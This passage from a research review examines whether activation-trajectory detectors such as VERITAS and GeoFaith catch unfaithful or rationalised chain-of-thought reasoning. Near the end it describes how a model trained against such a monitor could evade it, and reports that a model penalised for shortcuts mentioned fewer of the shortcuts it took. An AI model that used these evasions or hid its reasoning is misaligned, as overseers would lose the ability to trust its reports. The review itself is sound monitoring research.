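Sun and colleagues trained a logistic regression on several sets of features to predict correctness. Its AUROC, averaged over layers, was 0.63 for the movement from Step 1 to Step 2 and 0.81 for the final state, the activation just before the answer marker. Adding the last movement to the final state raised the average by about 0.02, to 0.83, with a peak of 0.87 at layer 29. The last movement is the difference between the last two recorded activations, so the path added here is very short.

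Even this small gain is doubtful, because the averages come from a single random seed. Over three seeds, with each method at its best layer, the final state scored 0.859 and the combined features 0.853, and both scores varied between seeds by more than that difference. The averages don't support Sun and colleagues' argument that correctness shows in how the model reaches its final state as well as in the state itself.

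The prediction holds up against some simpler explanations. The number of steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.649, and features based on the model's token probabilities gave 0.765. The combined features still scored 0.847 after the team resampled the data to balance solution length. Transfer was much weaker, with scores falling to 0.73 on competition mathematics, 0.64 on a broad knowledge test, and 0.60 on GSM8K problems that the model answered in its own format. The last result suggests that the predictor relies heavily on the solution's layout.

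*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) applies a probe throughout the trace and studies how its score changes. A classifier that used the whole series of scores beat a single-score probe in 38 of 49 scenarios. The endpoint mattered here too, because the most useful features for detecting harmful content described where the score settled. The most useful features for mathematical correctness were entirely different, so the two tasks shared no pattern of good reasoning.

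Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, predicted correctness from activation paths across the first 20% of a trace's tokens. On 86 competition problems, they obtained an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.88 in three Qwen2.5 models. Their features are the path's average position, spread, start, end and average velocity, plus the mean and variation of its speed. They note that the average velocity depends only on the start and end, because the intermediate movements cancel out. Only the two speed features depend on the order of the points in between, so most of the input describes where the activations lie rather than the route they take.

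### Recognising hard questions

An AUROC of 0.77 or more from the start of a trace seems to contradict the 0.63 that Sun and colleagues found for early steps. The most likely reason for the difference is that early activations reflect the difficulty of the question, and competition problems vary more in difficulty than grade-school ones. If half the questions were easy, with a 90% success rate, and half were hard, with a 30% success rate, a classifier that could only tell easy questions from hard ones would predict correctness with an AUROC of 0.81. It would still do no better than chance at telling correct from incorrect attempts at the same question.

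He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, tested for this directly. They sampled 32 traces per question from four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and trained probes to predict correctness from the activations at each step. They then calculated the AUROC across different questions and within single questions:

| Test | Across questions | Within a question |
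|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Logical deduction | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Most of what the probes seemed to detect about the path was therefore information about the question. The one clear exception was a distilled DeepSeek model on grade-school mathematics, where the score fell only from 0.63 to 0.62. These probes used activations from throughout the trace, so a predictor based on the final state might not fail in the same way. But Sun and colleagues generated only one solution per problem, so their AUROC always compares solutions to different questions and could reflect how hard those questions are. Testing on held-out questions, as Masoomi and colleagues did, doesn't rule this out, because a classifier can detect that an unfamiliar question is hard.

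He and colleagues also object to comparing traces by step number, because Step 2 may set up the problem in one solution and contain the main calculation in another. They instead place each step by its relative progress through the trace, then learn a direction that separates successful from unsuccessful attempts at the same question and stage. This improved the ranking of attempts, and pushing activations along the learned directions changed the outcomes. Activations therefore contain a signal about which attempts at a question are correct, though standard probes mostly miss it.

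A signal that partly reflects difficulty can still help decide when to use more computation, because that decision doesn't require knowing whether the written reasoning produced the answer. *Geometry of Divergence* follows agents through multi-turn tasks and found that failed attempts tended to reverse direction and settle too early. When these signs triggered extra reasoning, success on τ-Bench, a test of tool-using agents, rose from 24.1% to 39.6%, with 11.2% fewer tokens.

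### From scalar measures to full vectors

Paths across layers avoid the problem of unequal length. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) measured their average turning angle in three small models. The angle was 0.71 to 0.83 radians for reasoning prompts and 0.27 to 0.31 for prompts that varied only in wording. The differences between types of prompt almost disappeared with random embeddings, so they depend on training. The paper interprets curvature as a sign of how much computation a task needs. That is possible, but the prompts also differed in content.

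Distinguishing right answers from wrong ones is a harder test for curvature. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) gave models a question followed by a candidate answer and tried to tell from the activations whether the answer was right. They began with single numbers such as the size of each movement between layers (which they call velocity), its rate of change, two kinds of curvature and the total path length. Velocity worked best on Llama 3.1 8B, but no measure consistently matched the model's own accuracy. The results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model were even less consistent.

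They then kept the full displacement vectors, h_(ℓ+1) − h_ℓ, for every token and layer. They trained an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence in order, to classify the candidates from these vectors. The table shows the average accuracy of the LSTM and several variants when trained on one dataset and tested on eight others.

| Classifier | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy | Trained on OpenBookQA |
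|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe at the middle layer | 70.49% | 71.00% | 65.11% |
| Displacements, in order | 79.31% | 76.34% | 76.83% |
| Displacements, order ignored | 73.17% | 72.75% | 72.70% |
| Displacements, final token only | 73.68% | 76.08% | – |
| Raw activations, in order | 83.62% | 76.55% | 69.85% |

Keeping the order added about 4 to 6 points, but the classifier that ignores order is also a different type of network. Raw activations did better than displacements after training on two of the three datasets. The linear probe is a weak comparison because it uses one layer, while the LSTM uses all of them and has 4.76 million parameters.

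Some of the transfer results are also strange. The LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, scored 96.91% on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, while the one trained on BoolQ itself scored only 85.05%. A classifier does not usually beat one trained on the task being tested, so an artefact of the test format may account for some of the transfer.

The main result for the study of shape is that the scalar measures failed where the displacement vectors succeeded. A displacement vector shows what a layer adds to an activation in each of its thousands of dimensions. A classifier can use this to detect particular content, such as a representation of doubt, without measuring how straight or curved the path is. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) combines displacement with location. It also measures how much of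 the answer's wording a regression can recover from the detector's input, which is a useful check because a detector with access to the wording could simply learn vocabulary.

All these detectors judge answers that someone else supplied. Damirchi and colleagues leave the reasoning that models write for themselves to future work.

### Velocity and curvature under controlled logic

*The Geometry of Reasoning* tests whether the shape of a path follows the logic of a text when the wording changes. GPT-5 wrote 30 logical structures with 8 to 16 steps each, then rewrote each one for 20 topics and in four languages. The researchers ran the texts through Qwen and Llama models and averaged the final-layer activations within each step to get a path across steps. They defined velocity as the vector from one step to the next and used Menger curvature to measure how the path bends.

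The table shows how similar the paths in Qwen3 0.6B were for pairs of texts with the same logic, topic or language. The values are cosine similarities for position and velocity, and correlations for curvature.

| Texts share | Position | Velocity | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Logic, with steps shuffled | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

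The position of an activation path mostly reflects language, whereas its curvature follows the logical structure even when topic and language change. The pattern was similar in all six models, which ranged from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. This is the clearest evidence that curvature can reflect something about an argument's organisation.

It is less clear that logic causes the paths to bend at the same steps. Two texts with the same logical structure also have premises, conclusions, long sentences and words such as "if" and "therefore" in the same places, and any of these could produce the shared bends. Shuffling the steps also breaks this alignment, so it cannot separate the effect of logic from that of sentence form. A stricter control would keep the form and length of every step but make one inference invalid. The similarity in velocity is only 0.17, which is hard to reconcile with the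 paper's claim that logic governs velocity.

The authors limit their theory to how models process language, and state that they cannot relate their measures to the accuracy of generated answers. GPT-5 generated their texts, so the paths show how a model represents an argument it reads, but not whether a model's own answer would depend on such an argument.

### Graphs of clustered activations

Minegishi and colleagues built graphs from traces that the models wrote themselves, connecting clusters of activations in the order each trace visits them. They mainly compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model returned to earlier clusters far more often, with about five cycles per trace, and its graphs had larger diameters and higher small-world indices. Cycles were more common on harder tests. The researchers link them to moments when a model writes "wait" and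 rechecks its work.

More cycles did not always accompany better reasoning. On problems from the 2024 AIME competition, every trace from the 14-billion-parameter distilled model contained a cycle, but the 32-billion-parameter model had fewer traces with cycles and was more accurate. The smaller model sometimes switched between languages and repeated itself, which also creates cycles. A return to an earlier cluster may therefore be a useful check or a fault, as with the loops in text barcodes.

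Minegishi and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on two versions of a training set. The version known to give higher accuracy (56.7% against 50.0% on the AIME problems) also gave larger diameters. They suggest using diameter to judge training data, but a comparison of two versions of one dataset is weak evidence for that.

Trace length could explain much of this. If each step fell at random into one of 200 clusters, a trace with 20 steps would return to an earlier cluster more than half the time, and a trace with 40 steps almost always would. Reasoning models write longer traces than base models, and longer ones for harder problems, so cycles would become somewhat more common even if the models organised their reasoning in the same way. The main comparisons don't adjust for trace length.

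### No difference in a model that reasons in vectors

COCONUT trains a model to reason without words by feeding its activation vectors back in as input. If the shape of a path distinguishes good reasoning from bad, the difference might be clearest in such a model, because the path is the reasoning itself. Wang, Vu and colleagues tested this in *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025), using a COCONUT model based on GPT-2 that produces six vectors for each grade-school problem.

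Neither curvature nor directness differed significantly between right and wrong answers. The total turning angle averaged 9.32 radians for right answers and 9.38 for wrong ones (p = 0.161), and directness averaged 0.22 and 0.21 respectively (p = 0.637). Of the four measures tested, only the spread of the points around their centre differed significantly (p = 0.023), but the difference was small and would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple testing.

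The model's design may partly explain the result. Six points give four turning angles, so the average turn was about 133°, and the path almost doubled back each time. COCONUT uses two vectors per reasoning step, and the vectors form two clusters based on their position in the step. The path probably zigzags between these clusters whatever the problem, so its turning would vary little with correctness. GPT-2 is also small and old, and the result may not apply to models that reason in text.

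Wang and colleagues also replaced the vectors with noise, which reduced the share of problems with at least one right answer in five attempts from 39.20% to 12.59%. The model therefore needed the vectors for many problems, but could sometimes answer without them. Most studies in this section do not include such a test, and comparing right with wrong answers cannot replace it.

### Why longer paths look less direct

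Directness falls as a path gets longer even if the path has no structure. In a random walk with N steps of length 1, each in an independent random direction, the squared distance from the start grows by 1 per step on average, because the cross terms between different steps average to zero. After N steps the walk is typically about √N from its start and has travelled a distance of N, so its directness is about √N / N = 1/√N, or 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000.

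The rate of decline depends on how the points move. If they scatter independently around a fixed centre, the distance from start to end is about the length of a single step, so directness is close to 1/N and falls to 0.01 after only 100 steps. Real activations need not follow either pattern, so researchers have to estimate the effect of length from the data.

Length also affects measures of dimension. Masoomi and colleagues define the effective dimension of a path as the number of principal directions needed to account for a chosen share of its variance. This measure separated easy from hard problems with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. But a path with n points can vary in at most n − 1 directions, and models usually write more on hard problems. Gjølbye and colleagues measured the same quantity with a 90% share. Among reasoning models on programming problems, its median correlation with difficulty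 fell from +0.65 to +0.18 once they corrected for length, and on logic puzzles it fell from +0.58 to zero. A high AUROC for difficulty is therefore convincing only if it remains high when the paths compared are of equal length.

### Correcting for length in matched models

Gjølbye and colleagues designed their study to address this problem. They compared six reasoning models with five instruction-tuned baselines from the same families, with two of the reasoning models sharing a baseline. For example, they compared a distilled Qwen 7B model with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each model made five attempts at each of 500 competitive-programming problems, 500 mathematics problems and 500 satisfiability puzzles, which ask whether a set of logical conditions can all hold.

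The team calculated the difficulty scores from the success rates of 32 models. They fitted a formula in which model j solves problem i with probability σ(θ_j − b_i), where θ_j is the model's ability, b_i is the problem's difficulty, and σ converts any number into a probability. A model has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose difficulty equals its ability.

For each model and layer, they then fitted a regression of average directness D on trace length N:

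D = β₀ + β₁ log N + residual

The residual is how much more or less direct a path is than the model's usual path of that length. Suppose a short trace on an easy problem has a directness of 0.10, which is typical for its length, and a long trace on a hard problem has a directness of 0.03, when 0.02 is typical. The long trace is less direct than the short one but more direct than expected for its length. The researchers computed the rank correlation between the residuals and difficulty.

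On programming problems, the median correlation for reasoning models changed from −0.73 before the correction to +0.41 after it. These are the corrected medians in all three domains:

| Domain | Reasoning models | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

The paper reports that the sign reverses in all three domains. For reasoning models, the medians do reverse, though the one in mathematics is barely above zero. For baselines, the median became positive only on satisfiability. After the correction, harder problems no longer appear to produce much less direct paths in any domain, but reasoning models differ clearly from baselines only in programming.

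On programming tasks, all six reasoning models have a positive correlation, and the two that share a baseline have nearly the same one, about +0.40 and +0.41. The correlation appears within the first 10% of the trace. But it is much weaker among wrong answers, with a median of +0.10 for reasoning models, compared with +0.40 among right answers.

The form of the correction matters more. Gjølbye and colleagues also tried a regression on 1/√N, a regression of log D on log N, and a comparison of traces of similar length. The gap between reasoning models and baselines remained under the original correction and all three alternatives, but its size varied. Rank agreement with the original results was +0.96 for the regression on 1/√N, −0.003 for the regression of log D, and −0.62 for the comparison at similar lengths. The lack of agreement with the log D regression is a serious weakness, because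 that regression would fit both of the simple patterns above, 1/√N and 1/N.

The variability of curvature, a second measure in the study, was more consistent overall, with agreements of +0.96, +0.95 and +0.50. In programming, curvature tended to vary less on harder problems. But the median correlation for reasoning models ranged from −0.50 to −0.02 across the four methods, so the effect almost vanished under one of them.

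A steering experiment on the distilled Qwen 7B model shows how noisy these correlations can be. The team added vectors to the activations in three directions, at nine strengths. At strength zero the vectors have no effect, so the three conditions are identical, yet the correlations were +0.53, +0.37 and +0.32. At higher strengths, none of the directions had a consistent effect, including the one that best predicted difficulty. Removing every direction that linearly predicted difficulty left the correlation unchanged, but on the programming problems this removed only three of 3,584 dimensions, which could hardly have altered the path's overall shape.

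The term "directness" can also mislead, because a more direct path does not indicate a more single-minded argument. In the four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the association between difficulty and corrected directness was linked to sentences in which the model changed strategy or expressed doubt. This may be because a change of strategy moves the activations into a new region, so the path ends further from its start.

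### Why correctness and difficulty cannot stand in for faithfulness

As in the triangle problem, a trace can rationalise a correct answer that the model reached another way, and a model that relies on its trace can still get the answer wrong. A classifier trained on correctness learns to sort these traces by whether their answers are right, regardless of how the model reached them.

Difficulty can also mislead, because dependence on the trace rose with difficulty in Jia and Mu's data. A measure that tracked only difficulty would therefore correlate with dependence across questions of mixed difficulty. Gjølbye and colleagues caution that their corrected statistics do not directly measure reasoning quality.

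A fair test would compare traces on the same question that have similar lengths but differ in whether the answer depends on them. It would also check the path against its endpoint. Sun and colleagues suggest that reasoning might be unfaithful when the text sounds correct but the step activations are far from their usual regions, but they leave this to future work. Wang, He and colleagues do train trajectory detectors on faithfulness labels.

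## Detectors tested against faithfulness labels

A few studies train or test detectors on labels meant to capture faithfulness rather than correctness or difficulty. The most detailed is VERITAS, which Wang and colleagues released in October 2026. They tested it on the expert labels of FaithCoT-Bench and the planted-hint labels of BonaFide. VERITAS tracks a model's activations across layers and from the first sentence of a trace to the last, and it describes each activation by the words it makes the model likely to write.

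### The Jacobian lens

A language model's unembedding matrix converts its final-layer activations into scores for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to activations from lower layers. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), this family of tools has shown that predictions form gradually from layer to layer. But the logit lens mainly estimates the next token. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, measures how an activation influences what the model goes on to write, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains.

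For layer ℓ, the lens is a matrix:

J_ℓ = average over t of Σ ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t), summed over all positions t′ ≥ t

Here h_(ℓ,t) is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and L is the top layer. Each derivative measures how a small change in h_(ℓ,t) changes the top-layer activation at position t′. The sum covers the current token and every later one. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ maps it into the top layer's space, where the unembedding can turn it into token scores. The lens thus gives every token a direction at every layer. An activation that points along the direction for "check" tends to make the model write "check" at the current position or a later one.

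Any detector built on the lens shares the lens's limits. The lens describes activations one token at a time, and according to the survey it is informative mainly in the middle layers, at about 38% to 92% of the depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its matrix is an average that Wang and colleagues estimated from 1,000 Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens, so it may describe a long mathematical derivation less well.

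### Phases, anchors and features

VERITAS turns a trace into numbers in five steps:

1. A replay model, Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B, reads the question and the trace, and the software records its activations at the ends of sentences and clauses.
2. The method divides the trace into five equal phases and averages the activations in each, layer by layer. Every trace becomes a grid of layers and phases, however long it is.
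3. Some questions have both a faithful and an unfaithful trace. For these pairs, the method subtracts the unfaithful activations from the faithful ones and averages the differences in each cell of the grid.
4. From a list of 2,048 content words, it picks the five whose lens directions best match the average difference in each cell. These words are the anchors.
5. For a new trace, it computes the cosine between the activation in each cell and the direction of each anchor.

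Three sets of features summarise these cosines. Map averages over the anchors in each cell, so it shows where in the grid the activations resemble those of faithful traces. Profile keeps a separate average for each anchor, so it shows which words the activations align with most. Dynamics records how the cosines change from one cell to the next, and is the only set that measures the shape of a path.

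Suppose there are only two anchors, "check" and "answer", and their cosines at one layer are (0.1, 0.1), (0.2, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.1) in three successive phases. Both changes point the same way, so Dynamics, the cosine between them, is 1. If the third pair were (0.2, 0.2), the path would turn at a right angle and Dynamics would be 0. If the path went back to (0.1, 0.1), Dynamics would be −1. Dynamics therefore measures the familiar turning angle in a space whose axes are words. Five phases give only three turns per layer, and VERITAS also measures turns from layer to layer. Because the axes come from faithfulness labels, even Dynamics does not measure shape alone.

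A logistic regression then predicts the label. Wang and colleagues identified the anchors using separate questions and kept all traces of a question on the same side of each training split, which prevents the most obvious leaks.

On BonaFide, VERITAS may be detecting that a trace discusses the hint. Its ten most useful anchors for Qwen3-4B include "text", "provided", "statement" and "assess". BonaFide's faithful traces acknowledge the hint, and a trace that does so will often mention a statement provided in the question.

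A language model should also be able to detect this by reading the trace, since the answer is in the text. Wang and colleagues asked two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, whether each BonaFide trace disclosed the hint's influence. The models' balanced accuracies were 0.581 and 0.425. Scores this close to guessing probably reflect weak judges rather than hidden information, so the paper's large reported gain over them is little evidence for the value of activations.

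### Scores against simpler probes

Probes are a fairer comparison because they also learn from labelled activations. Wang and colleagues trained one probe on the last token of the trace. According to the appendix, a second probe scores every token and averages the scores, but the main text describes it as using the middle token. Neither probe uses the order of the activations. The table gives AUROCs.

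| Data | Qwen3, averaged probe | Qwen3, last-token probe | Qwen3, VERITAS | Llama, averaged probe | Llama, last-token probe | Llama, VERITAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide | 0.898 | 0.867 | 0.883 | 0.769 | 0.820 | 0.842 |
| Algebra | 0.683 | 0.788 | 0.840 | 0.695 | 0.748 | 0.758 |
| Logic | 0.424 | 0.594 | 0.744 | 0.590 | 0.616 | 0.645 |
| Misconceptions | 0.798 | 0.605 | 0.804 | 0.647 | 0.625 | 0.795 |
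| Biomedicine | 0.551 | 0.549 | 0.673 | 0.583 | 0.622 | 0.627 |

VERITAS beats both probes in nine of the ten comparisons. In four of those nine, it leads the better probe by 0.05 to 0.15, which is large enough to take seriously. In the other five its lead is at most 0.03, and in the tenth comparison it is slightly behind.

On BonaFide with Qwen3, the averaged probe has a higher AUROC than VERITAS (0.898 against 0.883) but a lower balanced accuracy (0.758 against 0.852). The probe therefore ranks the traces slightly better but does worse when a cut-off divides them into faithful and unfaithful. VERITAS gives the two classes equal weight in training and the probe does not, which matters because 87.5% of the traces are unfaithful. Choosing the probe's cut-off on separate data might remove much of the gap in balanced accuracy.

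The probes also had to use a single layer fixed in advance (layer 10 of 36 in Qwen3 and layer 9 of 32 in Llama), while VERITAS used many layers. The probes' layers were probably too early, since detection improved with depth in all three models that Mirtaheri and Belkin tested in their work on rationalisation.

### What the turning measure contributes

To find out how much of the performance comes from shape, we need the scores for each set of features. Wang and colleagues report these balanced accuracies, with the four parts of FaithCoT-Bench averaged:

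| Features | Qwen3, BonaFide | Qwen3, FaithCoT-Bench | Llama, BonaFide | Llama, FaithCoT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 0.814 | 0.684 | 0.841 | 0.640 |
| Profile | 0.819 | 0.705 | 0.838 | 0.629 |
| Dynamics | 0.840 | 0.668 | 0.833 | 0.643 |
| Dynamics and Profile | 0.831 | 0.689 | 0.854 | 0.622 |
| Dynamics and Map | 0.813 | 0.703 | 0.867 | 0.696 |
| All three | 0.848 | 0.723 | 0.884 | 0.697 |

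On its own, Dynamics performs about as well as the other feature sets. It is the best single set in two columns and the worst in the other two. Adding it to Map helps in three columns, by up to 0.056, and makes almost no difference in the fourth. Adding it to Profile helps on BonaFide but hurts on FaithCoT-Bench. Many of these differences are small given the amount of data. BonaFide has only 127 faithful traces, so a balanced accuracy near 0.85 has a standard error of nearly 0.02.

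The table omits the most important row, Map and Profile without Dynamics. Without it, we can't tell whether shape adds anything to a detector that already uses the content and location of the activations. The paper also reports a reduced version of VERITAS, but defines it as Dynamics with Map in one place and as Map with Profile in another. Its scores match the Dynamics and Profile row on BonaFide and the Dynamics and Map row on FaithCoT-Bench, so it appears to include Dynamics on both benchmarks and can't substitute for the missing row.

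On FaithCoT-Bench, flagging every wrong answer as unfaithful already gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.64. Dynamics alone reaches 0.668 with Qwen3 and 0.643 with Llama, so it may be detecting little more than wrong answers. All three sets together do clearly better, at 0.723 and 0.697.

### Trace length and transfer

Splitting a trace into phases gives every trace the same number of points, which avoids the simplest effects of length. But Dynamics misses small turns in long traces, because each phase averages over many sentences. When Wang and colleagues divided the BonaFide traces into three groups by length, Dynamics scored highest on the shortest traces (0.753), and its score declined as the traces grew longer. Map improved from 0.688 on short traces to 0.737 on medium ones, and Profile fell from 0.740 on medium traces to 0.703 on long ones.

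These scores are oddly low compared with those for BonaFide as a whole. Profile reaches 0.819 overall but at most 0.740 in any length group, and Dynamics reaches 0.840 overall but at most 0.753. If the predictions are the same, this can happen only if faithful and unfaithful traces differ in length and the detector benefits from the difference. The team may instead have retrained the classifier within each group, with less data. The paper doesn't explain the gap, so length remains a possible reason for part of the overall score.

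Wang and colleagues also trained the detector on one part of FaithCoT-Bench and tested it on another. When they reused the anchors but retrained the classifier, the detector kept 97% to 99% of its balanced accuracy. When they reused both, it kept 88% to 90%. These percentages overstate how well the detector transfers, because guessing already gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5. The full VERITAS detector kept 86% of its AUROC and the last-token probe kept 85%, for averages of about 0.66 and 0.54. VERITAS therefore retains some signal on new material, while the probe retains almost none. All of these tests use only the expert-labelled benchmark. Training on expert labels and testing on planted hints would show whether the detector has learned something that both kinds of label share.

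The most encouraging result for shape comes from training on Llama's activations and testing on Qwen3's. Dynamics kept 91% to 96% of its balanced accuracy, and Map kept 79% to 87%. The full detector kept 81% to 89%, so in this test Dynamics alone probably did better than all three sets together. Turning angles don't depend on the scale of a model's activations, which may be why they transfer well. But both models had read the same traces, so a turn that appears in both could come from the text, for instance where it moves from working out an answer to announcing it.

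### Activations from a model that only reads

Most of the traces came from models other than the two that replayed them. Of the four models that generated the FaithCoT-Bench traces, only Llama 3.1 8B was also used to replay them.

Replaying a trace is harmless when the model that wrote it reads it after the original prompt. Each activation depends only on the tokens up to that point, so rereading the text reproduces the original activations, apart from rounding differences. If a different model reads the trace, its activations are not guaranteed to match the original ones.

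Qwen3-4B has the same activations on two identical traces, even if one model worked out the answer and the other recalled it. VERITAS therefore can't separate such traces any better than the text-only detectors can. For traces by models other than Qwen3-4B, it is in effect a text classifier whose features come from a language model.

Such a classifier can still be useful. The reader model's activations may reflect whether a conclusion fits what came before, or whether the argument keeps to the question. Auditors could use replay on proprietary models, whose activations they can't record, if the developer publishes the full trace. But Wang and colleagues describe their method as verbalising "the model's computation", and for most of these traces that computation is the reader model's, not that of the model that wrote the trace. They don't report separate results for the traces that Llama 3.1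 8B both wrote and read, which would show whether access to the writing model's own activations helps.

The comparison also lacks a classifier trained on the same labels using only the words. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) shows why this matters, using a Qwen3-8B assistant that follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Just before the reasoning began, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664. A classifier based on word counts scored 0.631, so the probe's result doesn't by itself suggest that the model had committed to a decision early.

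### GeoFaith

GeoFaith also starts from activation paths, but its final score makes little use of them. Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2026) state in *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* that they target observable faithfulness, not causal faithfulness.

They compare the geometry of sound and flawed reasoning. They compress each activation to 32 numbers with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to summarise vectors and reconstruct them. For a pair of compressed states, they divide the length of the shortest route through neighbouring states by the straight-line distance. This distortion ratio tended to be lower for flawed reasoning, meaning that the routes between those states were more direct.

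That seems to fit the idea that a rationalising model has less to work out, but the two groups also differed in their input. The model received only the problem for sound reasoning, but also a hint or an incorrect response for flawed reasoning. The extra text alone could explain the separation between the groups.

The score for an individual trace has two components and does not use the distortion ratio. The first is the autoencoder's uncertainty about the final activation, which is high when that activation is unlike those in its training data. The second tracks the model's uncertainty about its answer. After each chunk of reasoning, Lv and colleagues insert the model's eventual answer and calculate the average entropy over the answer's tokens, which is low when the model strongly favours one continuation. They penalise long flat stretches, sudden jumps and repeated reversals in the resulting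 series.

For example, a trace whose entropy falls from 2.0 to 1.4, 0.8 and 0.2 receives no penalty for flatness, while one whose entropy stays at 0.1 throughout receives the full penalty. A trace that justifies an answer fixed in advance should have flat entropy, so flatness comes closest to measuring rationalisation. But a model that solves a problem in its first few lines and then checks its work will also produce a long flat stretch.

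On the two parts of FaithCoT-Bench that the paper uses, the results were modest:

| Model and data | Better of two probes | GeoFaith |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, logic | 0.551 | 0.602 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, misconceptions | 0.748 | 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, logic | 0.512 | 0.537 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, misconceptions | 0.647 | 0.711 |
| Qwen3-4B, logic | 0.499 | 0.557 |
| Qwen3-4B, misconceptions | 0.606 | 0.657 |

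GeoFaith has the higher AUROC in every row, but on logic it is not far above chance. In the same experiments, two older measures of how activations develop, CoE and CoT-Kinetics, scored between 0.46 and 0.55 in all three models, so they were no use for detecting unfaithful traces.

In an ablation, using only the final activation gave an average AUROC of 0.713 with Llama and 0.698 with Qwen2.5, while using only the entropy patterns over time gave 0.609 and 0.674. Combining them gave 0.756 and 0.729, so most of the performance comes from the final activation, and adding the entropy patterns raises the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.04. These averages appear to include tests of mathematical correctness as well as faithfulness.

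### Using a detector as a training reward

Lv and colleagues also use their GeoFaith score as part of the reward for training models. The reward is +1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus the GeoFaith score multiplied by a weight λ. Qwen3-4B trained this way averaged 73.9% accuracy over four tests, compared with 69.6% after the same training without the GeoFaith term. Its responses were also shorter, at about 3,100 tokens instead of 4,900. The share of steps that three language-model judges considered faithful rose from 76.9% to 82.6%.

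The judges agreed well with human readers, but both saw only the text, so their ratings can't show whether the answers had come to depend more on the reasoning. Accuracy and judged faithfulness both fell when λ was too large. The extra term may have competed with the reward for correct answers, or the models may have found ways to raise the score without reasoning better.

A model trained against such a detector could evade it by committing to an answer later so that its entropy falls smoothly, or by ending with an activation that the autoencoder scores as normal. The autoencoder stays fixed during training while the model changes, so a state it scores as normal may come to mean something else. A penalty on the text can backfire in a similar way. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that when a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied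 to a model's written reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts less openly, and a larger share of the shortcuts it took went unmentioned.

Mendi and Bent tried to reward an assistant directly for depending on its reasoning, giving it a bonus when cutting the reasoning short would have changed a correct decision. The bonus did not increase the measured dependence, and results differed more between training runs than between rewards. They suggest the bonus failed because the assistant could earn it by depending on having some text there, whatever the text contained. Their evidence is that replacing the missing text with neutral filler changed even more decisions than cutting the reasoning short.

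I don't expect the GeoFaith score to remain a reliable detector under strong training pressure, and the experiments don't show that it does. A convincing test would be to alter traces after training and check whether the answers change accordingly.

### Probes before and after the trace

The studies with the clearest evidence of rationalisation don't analyse the path of the reasoning trace. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B multiple-choice questions with and without hints. They called the reasoning motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, and aligned if it would have chosen that option anyway. They excluded traces that mentioned an expert or metadata hint, so the visible text revealed little about whether the reasoning was motivated.

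This design avoids two weaknesses of the VERITAS tests. The activations come from the model that wrote the trace, and the label comes from a second run of the same model instead of a reading of the text. The label still doesn't prove that a trace is rationalised, because a hint can change an answer by changing the reasoning that leads to it.

A probe at the end of the trace distinguished motivated from aligned cases better than GPT-5-nano, which read the whole trace. The advantage was clear for Qwen and Gemma and smaller for Llama. A probe applied before the first word of reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano. It could do this by detecting whether the hint agrees with the option the model already favours. On the harder task of also predicting which hints the model would resist, its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.82.

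A probe's accuracy depends heavily on where in the trace it is applied. In one example with Qwen, a probe at layer 20 identified the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the trace. Accuracy dropped towards 25%, which is chance, in the middle and rose again to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. However, the hinted option was also easy to recover when the model had not followed the hint, so recovering it doesn't show that the hint influenced the answer.

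Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, predicted the answer itself. They gave five instruction-tuned models yes-or-no questions and subtracted the average activation before "no" answers from the average before "yes" answers, always at the last token before the reasoning. This one direction predicted the final answer with these AUROCs:

| Task | Range over five models |
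|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993–0.998 |
| Plausibility of statements about sport | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where the models gained most from writing out their reasoning. We would expect this if the models work out those answers as they write.

Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction affects the answer by adding it to the activations while the model wrote. This changed answers more often than adding vectors of equal size in unrelated directions. In some traces, the model then invented facts to support the new answer, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". In others, it gave true premises but drew the opposite conclusion. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may have partly affected the final answer directly, because they kept adding it while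 the model wrote that answer.

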